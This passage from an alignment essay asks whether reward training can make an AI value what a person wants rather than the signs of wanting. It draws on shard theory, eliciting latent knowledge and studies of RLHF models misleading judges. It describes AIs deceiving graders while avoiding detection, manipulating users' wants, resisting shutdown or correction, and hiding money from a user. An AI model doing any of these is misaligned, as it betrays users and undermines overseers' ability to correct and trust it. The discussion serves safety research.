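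"Diamond" and "what this person wants" are both vague, though to different degrees, and the vagueness matters more for wants. Turner's robot can ignore the doubtful cases and fill the world with typical diamonds, whereas an assistant has to deal with the wants a person actually has. If she craves a cigarette and also wishes she didn't, the AI can't switch to someone whose wants are clearer.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay went further and doubted that a person has one true set of values. He compared the possible sets to fractions that approximate pi. 22/7 is easy to remember, 355/113 is more accurate, and neither is the one true approximation. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose utility function he programmed himself. An observer could describe its circuits as having various goals, but "the utility function I programmed" still refers to only one of them. This reply is less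 convincing when applied to people, because nobody programmed a utility function into them for the phrase to refer to.

Diamonds could exist even if nobody had ever thought of them, but what a person wants depends on how that person represents the world. Suppose a woman wants a healthy lawn and thinks clover is a sign of poor health, while the AI knows that clover enriches the soil. To work out what she wants, the AI has to represent both the lawn as it is and the lawn as she sees it, then judge whether she cares more about the lawn's health or about getting rid of the clover. It could know everything about lawns and still get this wrong. The two targets differ in kind because identifying a diamond doesn't require representing anyone's view of the world.

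The difference also affects training. In discussing the diamond story, Wentworth argued that a value is usually built from several concepts, like a sentence from words. Even "approach the diamond" needs more than the concept "diamond". If the trainers make systematic mistakes, and the agent can represent the mistaken pattern with a shorter sentence than the intended value, reinforcement may favour the mistaken pattern. For example, "the lawn has no clover" is shorter than "she gets the lawn that she would call healthy if she knew about clover".

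Two people, or one person on different days, can want opposite things, whereas diamond is the same material everywhere. The concept "what this person wants" can still stay fixed, because it is a relation, like "the nearest diamond", that picks out different things depending on who the person is and when the AI asks. An agent that values being near the nearest diamond doesn't need a new value each time it enters a new room.

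Variation in what people want makes training harder. If all the people in training want roughly the same things, a feature for "what she wants" and a feature for "what people like her usually want" will be active together and gain equal weight. To separate the two, the trainers would need to include cases in which people want unusual things, and reward the AI for providing them.

**An AI can change what a person wants.** Suppose someone wants a month in Japan. The AI could spend weeks arranging it, or it could persuade her that she would prefer an afternoon in the park. Either way, she ends up with what she wants. An AI that makes diamonds has no such shortcut, because persuasion can't turn glass into diamond. Demski treats this as the harder form of an old worry about AI systems that tamper with their own reward, because here the system tampers with the person. This is a difference in kind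 that would remain even if the AI understood her perfectly. An obvious remedy is to train the AI not to manipulate people, but that requires a clear enough concept of manipulation.

**Rewards from the person herself.** Wentworth worried that Turner's robot would learn to value whatever made the trainers press the button. Turner replied that, early in training, the robot has a concept of diamonds but not of how its trainers decide. That reply is weaker for an AI that learns about people from human writing, because it already has a concept of approval. When the woman it serves also gives the rewards, "she has what she wants" and "she approves" are likely to be active in the same trials.

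Designers can reduce this overlap. For example, she could write down what she wants and seal the note before the task, and someone else could compare the note with the result and give the reward. The difference therefore depends partly on how designers arrange the training. The other person would still need a good model of her to understand the note.

### Whatever she wants, or the thing she wants now

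"The AI values what she wants" can mean two things. Suppose she wants a piano, and an AI starts saving for one on her behalf. Halfway through, she decides she would rather have a kayak. If the AI values the particular thing she wanted, it will keep saving for the piano, and may even hide the money from her. If it values her getting whatever she wants, it will switch to saving for the kayak.

Philosophers call these the *de re* reading, about the thing, and the *de dicto* reading, about what someone said. The essay *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* gives the example of Jamal, who says he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. He may be in love with a particular woman he thinks is the prettiest (*de re*), or he may want to marry whoever is the prettiest (*de dicto*). If his friend Zora reports his wish, a listener must also work out whether "prettiest" means prettiest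 to Zora or to Jamal. An AI has to make similar distinctions whenever it represents what someone wants.

As long as the person wants the piano, every reward strengthens both "piano" and "what she wants", so rewards can't distinguish the two until she changes her mind. Once she prefers the kayak, penalizing the AI for buying the piano separates them, as the sapphires separated "shiny" from "diamond". But rewarding it for buying the kayak also strengthens "kayak". She, or people like her, would have to change their minds about many different things before the general concept became stronger than the concepts of particular objects.

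An agent can have the *de dicto* value before it knows much about her, which is a practical advantage. Demski calls this a compressed pointer, because the goal of cooperating with someone may be far simpler than a full account of her goals. If an AI with this value buys the piano because it hasn't heard about the kayak, it has made a factual mistake that better information will correct. An AI whose goal is for her to have a piano will still buy one after hearing about the kayak.

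But the *de dicto* value also gives the AI a reason to change her wants. An AI that values her having a piano gains little by altering her tastes, except to stop her interfering, while an AI that values her getting whatever she wants might talk her into wanting a harmonica, which is easier to provide. Demski considers having the AI serve only the wants she has at the moment it chooses. It would then gain nothing by changing them, because her later wants wouldn't affect its current choice. But its goals would change whenever her wants did, so it might undo its own earlier work. Demski also considers fixing the target to her wants at the moment she switches the AI on. That is more stable, but if her wants later changed, the AI might refuse to let her switch it off because it would still be serving her original ones.

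### Human flourishing as an alternative

An AI could value human flourishing without tracking anyone's wishes. A paediatrician can tell that a baby is thriving without knowing what the baby wants. If flourishing consists of things like health, friendship and knowledge, the AI needs a good model of people but doesn't need to see the world through their concepts, which makes flourishing more like diamond in this respect. The AI also can't increase flourishing just by persuading people to want less, unless satisfied wants are a large part of flourishing. Flourishing also covers people whom nobody in the training has thought of. A genocide reduces human flourishing even if the news never reports it, although trainers who see only the news would still give the wrong rewards.

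"Flourishing" is a vaguer target than "what this person wants." People can usually agree on whether a woman wanted a kayak, at least after asking her, but they may never agree on whether a contented hermit is flourishing. An AI trained on one group's answers would learn that group's view of flourishing.

It is also uncertain whose wants the AI would care about. *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* considers an AI that learns values by watching what people do. Seeing that humans care about humans, it might reasonably conclude that one should care about one's own kind, which for an AI would mean other AIs. Or it might conclude that one should care about whatever has the qualities people admire in themselves, and decide that AIs have more of them. Reinforcement is less likely to produce the first mistake, because trainers would reward the AI for benefiting people, not AIs. To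 rule out the second, they would need training cases in which the people the AI should help lack the admired qualities.

What a person wants can conflict with her flourishing. Suppose she wants to leave a secure job to write novels, and the AI correctly predicts several years of debt and loneliness. An AI that values her getting what she wants will help her resign, while one that values her flourishing may try to stop her. It may also resist correction if its designers come to prefer a different idea of flourishing, because it will expect the change to lead to less of what it values. Demski would rather start by teaching an AI that its task is to learn human values, partly because later mistakes would then be easier to fix.

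A defender of shard theory questioned whether a value with such an uncertain object would be easy to instil, and compared it with an ordinary human value, that people should have plenty of resources and be free to use them wisely for their own purposes. This value lies somewhere between wants and flourishing. An AI that held it would leave the would-be novelist free to resign. The AI wouldn't have to decide whether she really wants to, and it would have no reason to talk her into wanting less. Its trainers could also check much of what they were rewarding, since a person's savings and options are easier to observe than her wishes.

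## Can reward tell what a person wants from the signs of wanting it?

Turner's trainers used a sapphire to separate valuing diamonds from liking shiny things. To separate valuing what a person wants from valuing the signs that she wants it, trainers need cases in which she wants something without showing it and cases in which she seems to want something but doesn't. They also need someone who knows what she wants in each case.

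Suppose an AI runs errands for a woman named Ruth. It can bring her an object or leave it where it is, and its trainers reward it for bringing what she wants and penalise it for bringing anything else. When Ruth wants something, she usually asks for it, chooses it over other things, smiles when she gets it and rates it well later. The grader, who decides the reward, usually believes that she wants it. Reward could teach the AI to value any of these five signs instead of the want itself.

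### Building the contrast set

| Rival | Sign without the want | Want without the sign | Who could label the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her request | Abroad, she orders tripe by mistake | She would like a lift but is too proud to ask | Ruth, in private |
| Her smile | She smiles at her aunt's ugly vase | She wants a blood test and grimaces throughout | Ruth, if her aunt won't hear |
| Her choice | She picks up anchovies, thinking they are tuna | She wants a concert ticket but thinks they have sold out | Someone who knows both the facts and what she believes |
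| Her later rating | She gives five stars to a garage that never repaired her brakes | She rates a knee operation badly while it still hurts | A mechanic, or Ruth a year later |
| The grader's belief | The grader assumes she likes flowers, as most people do | The grader has no idea that she collects bus tickets | Someone better informed than the grader |

Both kinds of case help train the AI to value what she wants rather than her smile. A penalty for bringing another ugly vase lowers the weight on "she smiles", and a reward for arranging the blood test raises the weight on "she wants this" without raising the weight on "she smiles".

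The example of the tin of fish comes from the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). A shopper who picks up anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and be wrong about what is in the tin. Trainers can stage this case by asking Ruth what she is shopping for and then swapping the labels on the tins. They then know both what she wants and what she is holding, so the case is about as clear as the one with the sapphire. The cases about requests and smiles are harder because they depend on Ruth being frank and knowing what she wants.

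The grader's belief is the hardest rival to remove. If Ruth's sister corrects the grader's mistakes, the reward matches the sister's belief instead of the grader's. Except when someone enters the wrong reward by accident, the reward always matches the belief of whoever has the final say, so no training case can penalise the AI for relying on that belief. The trainers can only try to make sure that the belief is true.

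### A hundred errands

To see how much the labels matter, we can combine the signs into one feature, "looks wanted", which is active when the grader's evidence suggests that Ruth wants the thing. A second feature, "want", is active when she actually wants it. Both weights start at zero, so the AI brings each thing half the time, and the learning rate is 1. As with the diamonds, a case where acting earns a reward of 1 adds an average of 0.25 to the weight of each active feature, and one where acting earns −1 subtracts 0.25.

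Suppose there are 100 cases. In 45 of them Ruth wants the thing and appears to want it, and in another 45 she neither wants it nor appears to. In five she wants it but doesn't appear to, and in the last five she appears to want it but doesn't. The table gives the average change from each group, first if the reward follows the evidence and then if it follows the truth.

| Cases | "want", by evidence | "looks wanted", by evidence | "want", by truth | "looks wanted", by truth |
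|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 wanted, looks wanted | +11.25 | +11.25 | +11.25 | +11.25 |
| 45 neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 wanted, doesn't look it | −1.25 | 0 | +1.25 | 0 |
| 5 looks wanted, isn't | 0 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| **Total** | **+10** | **+12.5** | **+12.5** | **+10** |

The ninety easy cases strengthen both features equally, so the other ten determine which is strengthened more. A grader who judged four of those ten correctly would be right in 94 of the 100 cases but would still strengthen "looks wanted" more, and one who judged five correctly would strengthen both equally.

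If the reward keeps following the evidence, the gap widens. Once the AI almost always acts when both features are active, it learns very little from those 45 cases. It still receives penalties for bringing things Ruth wants but doesn't seem to want, and these begin to push the weight on "want" back down.

The example assumes that both features are equally active. If pretraining had given the AI a concept of wanting so vivid that "want" was active at 1.5, that feature would gain 15 from the first update and start ahead even with rewards that follow the evidence. A few bad labels therefore don't settle what the AI learns, but they do mean that the intended concept needs some other advantage.

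### Careless mistakes and predictable ones

A grader who judges by the evidence mislabels 10 cases in 100. A grader who knows the truth but gives the wrong label at random 10% of the time makes as many mistakes on average, but the effect on training is different. Random mistakes shrink every average change by a fifth, so "want" gains 10 and "looks wanted" gains 8. Under the grader who judges by the evidence, "want" also gains 10, but "looks wanted" gains 12.5.

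The mistakes that *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* allows for are mostly careless ones, such as a trainer's hand slipping. These could skew a small batch of cases by chance, but adding more cases would correct the skew. That wouldn't work if the grader made the same mistake every time.

A grading mistake counts as random here only if nothing the AI represents can predict it. Suppose the grader gets tired on Friday afternoons and approves almost anything. These mistakes are noise to an AI with no concept of Fridays or tiredness. Once its world model includes the grader's working week, the AI has a feature that predicts the mistakes, and they begin to strengthen that feature. The diamond story's tolerance of mistakes may therefore shrink as the AI learns more about its graders.

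The agent doesn't need to understand its graders in any depth for this to happen, because a simple pattern in their mistakes can be enough. In the comments on Turner's essay, Wentworth mentioned an experiment in which people trained a robot to grasp a ball, and it learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.

One defender of shard theory replied that rewards only need to be right in the situations the agent encounters before it is capable enough to protect its own values. This makes it much easier to train an agent to value diamonds, since trainers can keep fakes out of the room. It helps less with training an agent to value what Ruth wants, because polite smiles and mistaken orders are part of any ordinary week.

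There may also be more concepts close to "want" than to "diamond". Another participant in these debates suggested that an imprecise reward works when few natural concepts lie near the target, because training will settle on the nearest one. If there are many, training will probably settle on one of the others. Ruth's whims, her needs, what she would say she wants and what she will be glad of later are all sensible concepts, and on most errands they call for the same action.

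### Reporting the truth or predicting the grader

The same problem arises for a diamond when people see it only through a camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video people would like best. Some videos look good only because someone has tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake.

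To predict such a video, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. ARC therefore wants to train an additional part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The problem of getting an AI to report facts that it represents but its observers can't see is called eliciting latent knowledge.

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, and two different kinds of reporter would do well on those. The *direct translator* finds the answer in the AI's world model and translates it into terms people understand. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly, but where people make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake.

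In Ruth's case, the direct translator corresponds to an AI that acts on "want", and the human simulator to one that acts on the grader's belief. Accurate labels only make the two earn equal reward, so the result depends on which one the network learns more readily.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the reporters. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Ruth could similarly decide in secret what she wants, behave as if she wanted something else, and then label the case herself. An AI that predicted an ordinary observer's beliefs would do badly on these cases.

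But an AI could instead predict what an extremely careful observer would conclude after considering every trick a person might play. This AI would do as well in training as one that tracked the truth. The two AIs would differ only in cases that depend on something no human understands, and nobody could label those cases. An AI might produce such cases if it knew Ruth well enough to influence her in ways no psychologist could recognise.

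Rewarding some general property of honest answers has similar difficulties. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance by being harder to predict. A human simulator could pass this test without being any more honest, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

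ARC rejects a method if it can think of any plausible AI on which the method would fail. Its counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. But ARC also makes its problem easier by asking only about plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room. It leaves out borderline cases and expects its methods to miss subtle manipulation, and questions about what someone wants often involve one or the other.

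### "Don't mislead" and "don't get caught"

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, makes a stronger prediction about rewards that depend only on an AI's visible behaviour and the state of the world, which include nearly all rewards in current use. If graders penalise the lies they notice, the AI receives the same rewards as if they were penalising it for getting caught. Successful lies earn rewards, so training reinforces "don't get caught misleading" more consistently than "don't mislead". Similarly, in Ruth's errands, the concept that fits most of the rewards gains 10, while the one that fits them all gains 12.5.

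Byrnes also expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading" before "don't mislead". Both concepts require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. But when the AI gets caught, the other person is immediately and visibly annoyed. This argument seems weaker for a network already trained on a lot of text about lying, because it may have both concepts before anyone rewards it.

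Byrnes also does not expect a preference for simple rules to help much. Game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. An AI could learn "follow the rules, except when nobody will find out" in the same way.

An obvious response is to set traps in which the AI seems to have a chance to deceive someone unobserved, and to penalise it for trying, but the AI might learn to recognise the traps. Byrnes compares it to a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times. The punishments taught him which escapes fail without making him want to stay, so he will still leave if a riot leaves the guards dead and the gates open.

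The comparison assumes that the AI already wants something it couldn't get by being honest, as the prisoner wants to be free. Byrnes thinks it does because an AI can only learn rules by sometimes breaking them, and some of those violations will go unnoticed and be rewarded. The strength of the resulting motive will depend on how often that happens. If only one case of each kind in Ruth's hundred were misleading, the gains would be 12 and 12.5, and a modest initial advantage for the intended concept could outweigh the difference.

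Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that works like a brain, or language models that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. In 2025 he thought training chatbots on human ratings was too weak to produce elaborate scheming, though he noted that models trained to solve problems with checkable answers often lied and cheated.

The grader's belief may also have an advantage over the other rivals because it is relevant to every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because it is reinforced in more contexts. A smile matters only on errands where someone sees Ruth's face, but her grader has a belief about every errand. Diamonds had this advantage in the diamond story because every task ended with one. "What the person wants" could have it too, if every training task served someone's wants.

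### Which correlate do trained agents learn?

The best-known experiments on this question used physical targets. In one, which used the video game CoinRun, an agent trained by Langosco and colleagues ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them.

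The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value something that correlated with the coin, and the actor had learned to do something that correlated with what the critic valued. Something similar could happen to Ruth if a network trained to imitate her ratings learned to give high ratings to smiles, and an assistant trained on that network's ratings learned to tell jokes.

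Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer correlates of the goal that are simpler than the goal or occur more often. In another game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When they then put it in levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. Requests and smiles are like the keys because they are easier to detect than wants, and trainers see them far more often than firm evidence of what someone wanted.

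Success rates can hide this kind of failure. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that moved right at random, without looking for the coin, got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done better only because of its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained with the study's method, ACE, went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. Similarly, an assistant that gave Ruth what she wanted 90% of the time might be doing no better than one that just obeyed her requests.

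In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how often a model's answers were correct with how often people believed they were. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people would rate highly. Someone who asks a question generally wants a correct answer, so her belief that she has received one is a sign that she got what she wanted.

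The researchers trained fairly small models, with about 7 billion weights, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward came from a network that imitated human judgments, either of arguments like these or of chatbot answers in general. In the programming task, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

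The researchers then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each reading answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
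| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three versions, but they became much more convincing. Some answers to the reading questions contained selective quotes from the passage or invented evidence. Many of the incorrect programs were harder to read and passed every test the judges wrote.

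This result is what we would expect from the hundred errands when rewards follow the evidence. But the experiment doesn't show that the models had a goal about what people believe. A model that had learned to cite evidence confidently and avoid common bugs would have produced the same results. These models were also much weaker than current ones, and the tasks may have been so hard for them that they could improve only how their answers looked.

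Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code in response to a hidden trigger. But it did no better than chance at identifying the convincing wrong answers from the models in this experiment.

### Wants that nobody has shown

Even a perfect contrast set would cover only a small part of what Ruth cares about. She doesn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, but she may never have seen or mentioned one. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. People care about many more outcomes than they can show preferences about, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. The problem grows with the AI's abilities, because a more powerful AI can bring about more outcomes that nobody has encountered.

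His solution relies on the fact that people value many things because of what they lead to. Anyone can predict Ruth's attitude to scorpions from her wish to stay healthy. In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is:

***V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over all the outcomes *x* that *o* affects**

Here *r*(*o*) is how much she values *o* for its own sake, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much *o* changes the expected value of *x*, according to her own beliefs. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would reduce her risk from 20% to 8%. The expected value rises from −20 to −8, an impact of 12. If she also slightly dislikes needles, so that *r*(*o*) is −1, the vaccination is worth 11 to her.

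An AI could also reason from what a person does to what she wants. If it sees Ruth getting vaccinated, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict what else she would do to avoid it. An AI that had learned only that she chooses vaccinations couldn't make this prediction.

This would help with the contrast set, because a concept of wanting built this way would apply even where the visible signs are missing. Ruth hasn't asked anyone to keep scorpions out, smiled at their absence or rated it. An AI that removes one anyway is probably relying on more than her requests and reactions. It might still be relying on what the grader believes she wants, since any grader would also infer that she doesn't want scorpions.

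De Font-Reaulx assumes that the AI aims to maximise the values it infers. His proposal could therefore give the AI a better concept of what Ruth wants, but reinforcement would still have to connect that concept to the AI's actions.

### Getting better labels

Some mistakes become apparent only later, when Ruth's brakes fail or the knee she complained about stops hurting. Trainers could record what the AI did and withhold the reward until they know how things turned out. But the longer they wait, the more likely it is that Ruth has changed her mind, perhaps because the AI persuaded her. The sealed note described earlier would preserve what she originally wanted, but it wouldn't reveal a failure that nobody notices, such as money missing from an account she doesn't check.

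Trainers could investigate some cases thoroughly afterwards instead of judging them all by appearances. If they picked 20 of the 100 errands at random and found out the truth about each, they would expect to correct two of the ten misleading cases. "Want" would then gain 10.5 and "looks wanted" 12, so "looks wanted" would still be ahead. If they trained only on the 20 checked cases, "want" would gain 2.5 and "looks wanted" 2. Training on a small set of checked cases can therefore work better than training on a larger set that includes unchecked ones.

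Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to make the checking easier. Graders could penalize an answer only when they are confident it is wrong. A second AI could point out how they might be mistaken, and researchers could try to find the few cases that most influence what the model learns, then relabel or discard them. The required accuracy may still be very high. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 training cases, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000, and if it needs a billion, the rate has to be something like one in a billion. ARC thinks this might be achievable for plain facts if graders can skip the doubtful cases. When graders are judging what a person wants, however, skipping doubtful cases would remove many of those that separate a want from its signs.

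**Using different graders.** If Ruth's sister, her doctor and a stranger share the grading, the AI can't rely on the weaknesses of just one of them. If each would misjudge a misleading case 30% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong about 22% of the time. But the same forged receipt could fool all three. Wentworth makes this point about imperfect values in general, arguing that whatever causes one stand-in to fail will probably cause others to fail too. The AI could also learn to satisfy whoever is grading.

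A grader who has had no contact with the AI would be harder for it to win over. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues propose that the people who evaluate a possible future should not be the people living in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. They acknowledge that the evaluators' preferences may differ from the inhabitants'. A stranger who grades Ruth's errands, for example, may not understand why anyone would want a bus ticket from 1974.

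Sometimes even a complete investigation wouldn't settle which label graders should give. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes that it will hardly affect his health. Graders could know exactly what he believes, what cigarettes would do to him and what he would choose if he knew the truth, and still have to decide whether to reward an AI for bringing him a packet.

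## Do trained models have concepts of human wants, and does training use them?

The example of Ruth's errands depends on the AI having a feature for what she wants, separate from its features for signs of it, such as her requests and smiles. Without that feature, rewards can only strengthen the features for the signs. Researchers have looked for features like this inside language models and found several that come close. It is harder to tell whether training uses them.

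### Will an AI divide up the world as people do?

Turner's diamond story relied on the natural abstraction hypothesis, and a similar story about wants would need it even more. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many kinds of mind shaped by evolution or training in this world will arrive at roughly the same concepts. The second is that these are mostly the concepts people use. The third is that they capture the information about a thing that still matters far away from it.

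A water bottle contains something like 10²⁴ particles, but someone across the room can track its position and orientation with six numbers. The motion of one molecule affects its neighbours, and then noise wipes out the trace. Wentworth has proved a version of this, called the telephone theorem, for worlds in which things directly affect only what is near them. Information survives over a long enough distance only if every step along the way preserves it almost perfectly. An agent that wants to predict or influence distant things therefore has a reason to track the few quantities that survive.

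Wentworth also estimates that a baby would need about 2^1,000,000 examples to learn the word "apple", instead of one or two, if it had to choose among all the possible ways of sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and everything else.

The theorem doesn't yet cover which agents will converge. Wentworth acknowledges that a network could perform perfectly while scrambling everything on the way in and unscrambling it on the way out. He expects training to favour strategies that still work when the data or the weights change a little, and he thinks natural concepts hold up better under such changes. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned a finding that may be related. Networks can memorise pictures with random labels, but this takes them longer than learning the correct labels.

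It's less clear that the hypothesis covers wants. It was made for things like trousers, windows and trees, which people care about, but Ruth's wish for a new window is a different sort of thing from the window. Wentworth has put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but he is less sure whether "human values" is one.

Mathematical work on natural latents hasn't settled this. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes that work for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely dealing with anything like friendship or goodness. Its own list of concepts to work through runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't include wanting or flourishing. The essay is a plan for future work, so it offers no evidence either way.

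One comment on the essay groups "flourishing" with "pest", "contamination" and "honesty", words whose definitions include a judgement that the thing is good or bad. For example, whether a fox is a pest depends partly on whether you keep hens. If "flourishing" works like this, an AI could know everything about a person's health and friendships and still need to learn whose judgement to apply. "What she wants" has less of this problem, because it is mostly a question about her psychology.

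### Yudkowsky's doubt

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from this one hypothesis. He imagines an extreme case in which nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into the AI's internal language. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Telling the AI to do what we mean wouldn't help, because it couldn't represent what we mean. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about this, and thinks that a 99% chance of doom would be a reasonable estimate if he were.

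Yudkowsky's reply took a less extreme position than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences from human concepts in concepts about action, and much larger ones in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease isn't a property of the environment, and an AI that has nothing like effort may have no use for the idea. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective too, and that most people don't notice because they mistake the boundary for a feature of the world.

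Several commenters answered that an AI that predicts people has to model what goes on inside them anyway. People behave roughly as though they are pursuing goals, so an efficient model of them should contain those goals. One commenter thought it should also contain what people would come to want after more reflection. As he watches a younger cousin grow up, he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will care about later. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes on it. Another commenter objected that people's professed values often differ from what they pursue. But a good predictor would need to model both, because people's beliefs about themselves affect what they do.

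Wentworth seems right to have later suggested that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that predicts humans, even if the AI never applies it to its own thinking. Designers could then use the concept, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically. Language models should likewise learn "what she wants" as a concept about her, but their own choices may or may not depend on it.

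Even a shared concept might be slightly wrong. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* guesses that the most natural concept of human values is a compressed version of the values we would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue. A compressed version of Ruth's wants might predict nearly everything she does but leave out the bus tickets.

Neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky expects current training methods to make an AI reliably pursue what its builders intend, even if the AI has the right concept. This agreement matters more for shard theory than their disagreement about concepts. Yudkowsky had guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about training than about concepts. Wentworth doubted it, since he doesn't expect current methods to work reliably either, and thought this issue was more likely to divide Yudkowsky from optimists such as Pope.

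### Concepts that arrive before the rewards

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the order in which AIs learn things helps their designers. He makes the point in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that training produces strange motives. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. But people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have made them want it. Instead, it made them want things they could recognise, such as food and sex.

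A language model is trained on text about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty long before anyone rewards it for being helpful. The update rule only adds weight to features that are active, so this early exposure is an advantage over evolution. Carlsmith doesn't claim that it is enough. A model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, and he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if we understood them. Researchers often find human-like features inside networks, but he warns that this may be partly because those are the features they can recognise.

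### Looking for beliefs, wants and welfare

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. To look for a concept, researchers record these numbers for many texts and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from them. If the probe works on new texts, the layer contains the information in a form that later layers could easily use. To test whether later layers do use it, researchers change the numbers and see whether the output changes. In one method, called steering, they add a fixed vector to the numbers.

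**Beliefs.** The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with stories in which a character doesn't know something the reader knows. Probes on two fairly small models could pick out what the character believed and, separately, what was true. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed how well they did on such tasks, including some the probes had not been trained on. Later work found more reliable representations of belief in larger models. An AI needs to separate what a person believes from what is true to understand Ruth's mistake with the anchovies.

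Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how three larger models track what a person believes. Suppose Bob fills a cup with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and someone asks what Carla believes her cup contains. The model has already tagged each person, cup and drink as first or second, and stored the matching tags together. To answer, it uses the tags for Carla and her cup to find the tag "second drink", then uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee".

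The researchers checked this by copying internal activity from another story, where the answer was the first drink, tea. When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from an earlier layer, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in Bob and Carla's story but not the right answer to either question. This makes sense if the earlier layer held only the tag "first drink". The 80 stories were simple and the model already answered them correctly, but the researchers found the same mechanism on a second set of stories.

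**Wants.** The closest study to our question is Alex Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (2026). In each pair of messages, someone shows a language model something they made, such as a birdhouse. In one version they say they are proud of it, and in the other they ask to hear its flaws. Both messages end with identical words. Kwon wrote eight pairs of openings, trained a probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, reading the model's state just before it replied.

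The probe identified what the sender wanted with 100% accuracy in all six models tested, while a classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about chance. Kwon also tested versions of two models from before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the probe scored 99%. For this want at least, the concept was present before instruction tuning, as Carlsmith's argument requires.

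Only the people who wanted criticism had made an explicit request, so the probe might have been detecting the request rather than the want. Kwon therefore wrote messages in which everyone made an explicit request, and accuracy stayed between 90% and 100%. In a harder version, nobody said what they wanted, and the messages gave only context, such as that the birdhouse was a present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio. Accuracy was still 87–95%, compared with 65% for counting words. But presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. When a probe trained on warm messages was tested on neutral ones, accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%. The models seem to represent the want separately from warmth, but not in quite the same way in every context.

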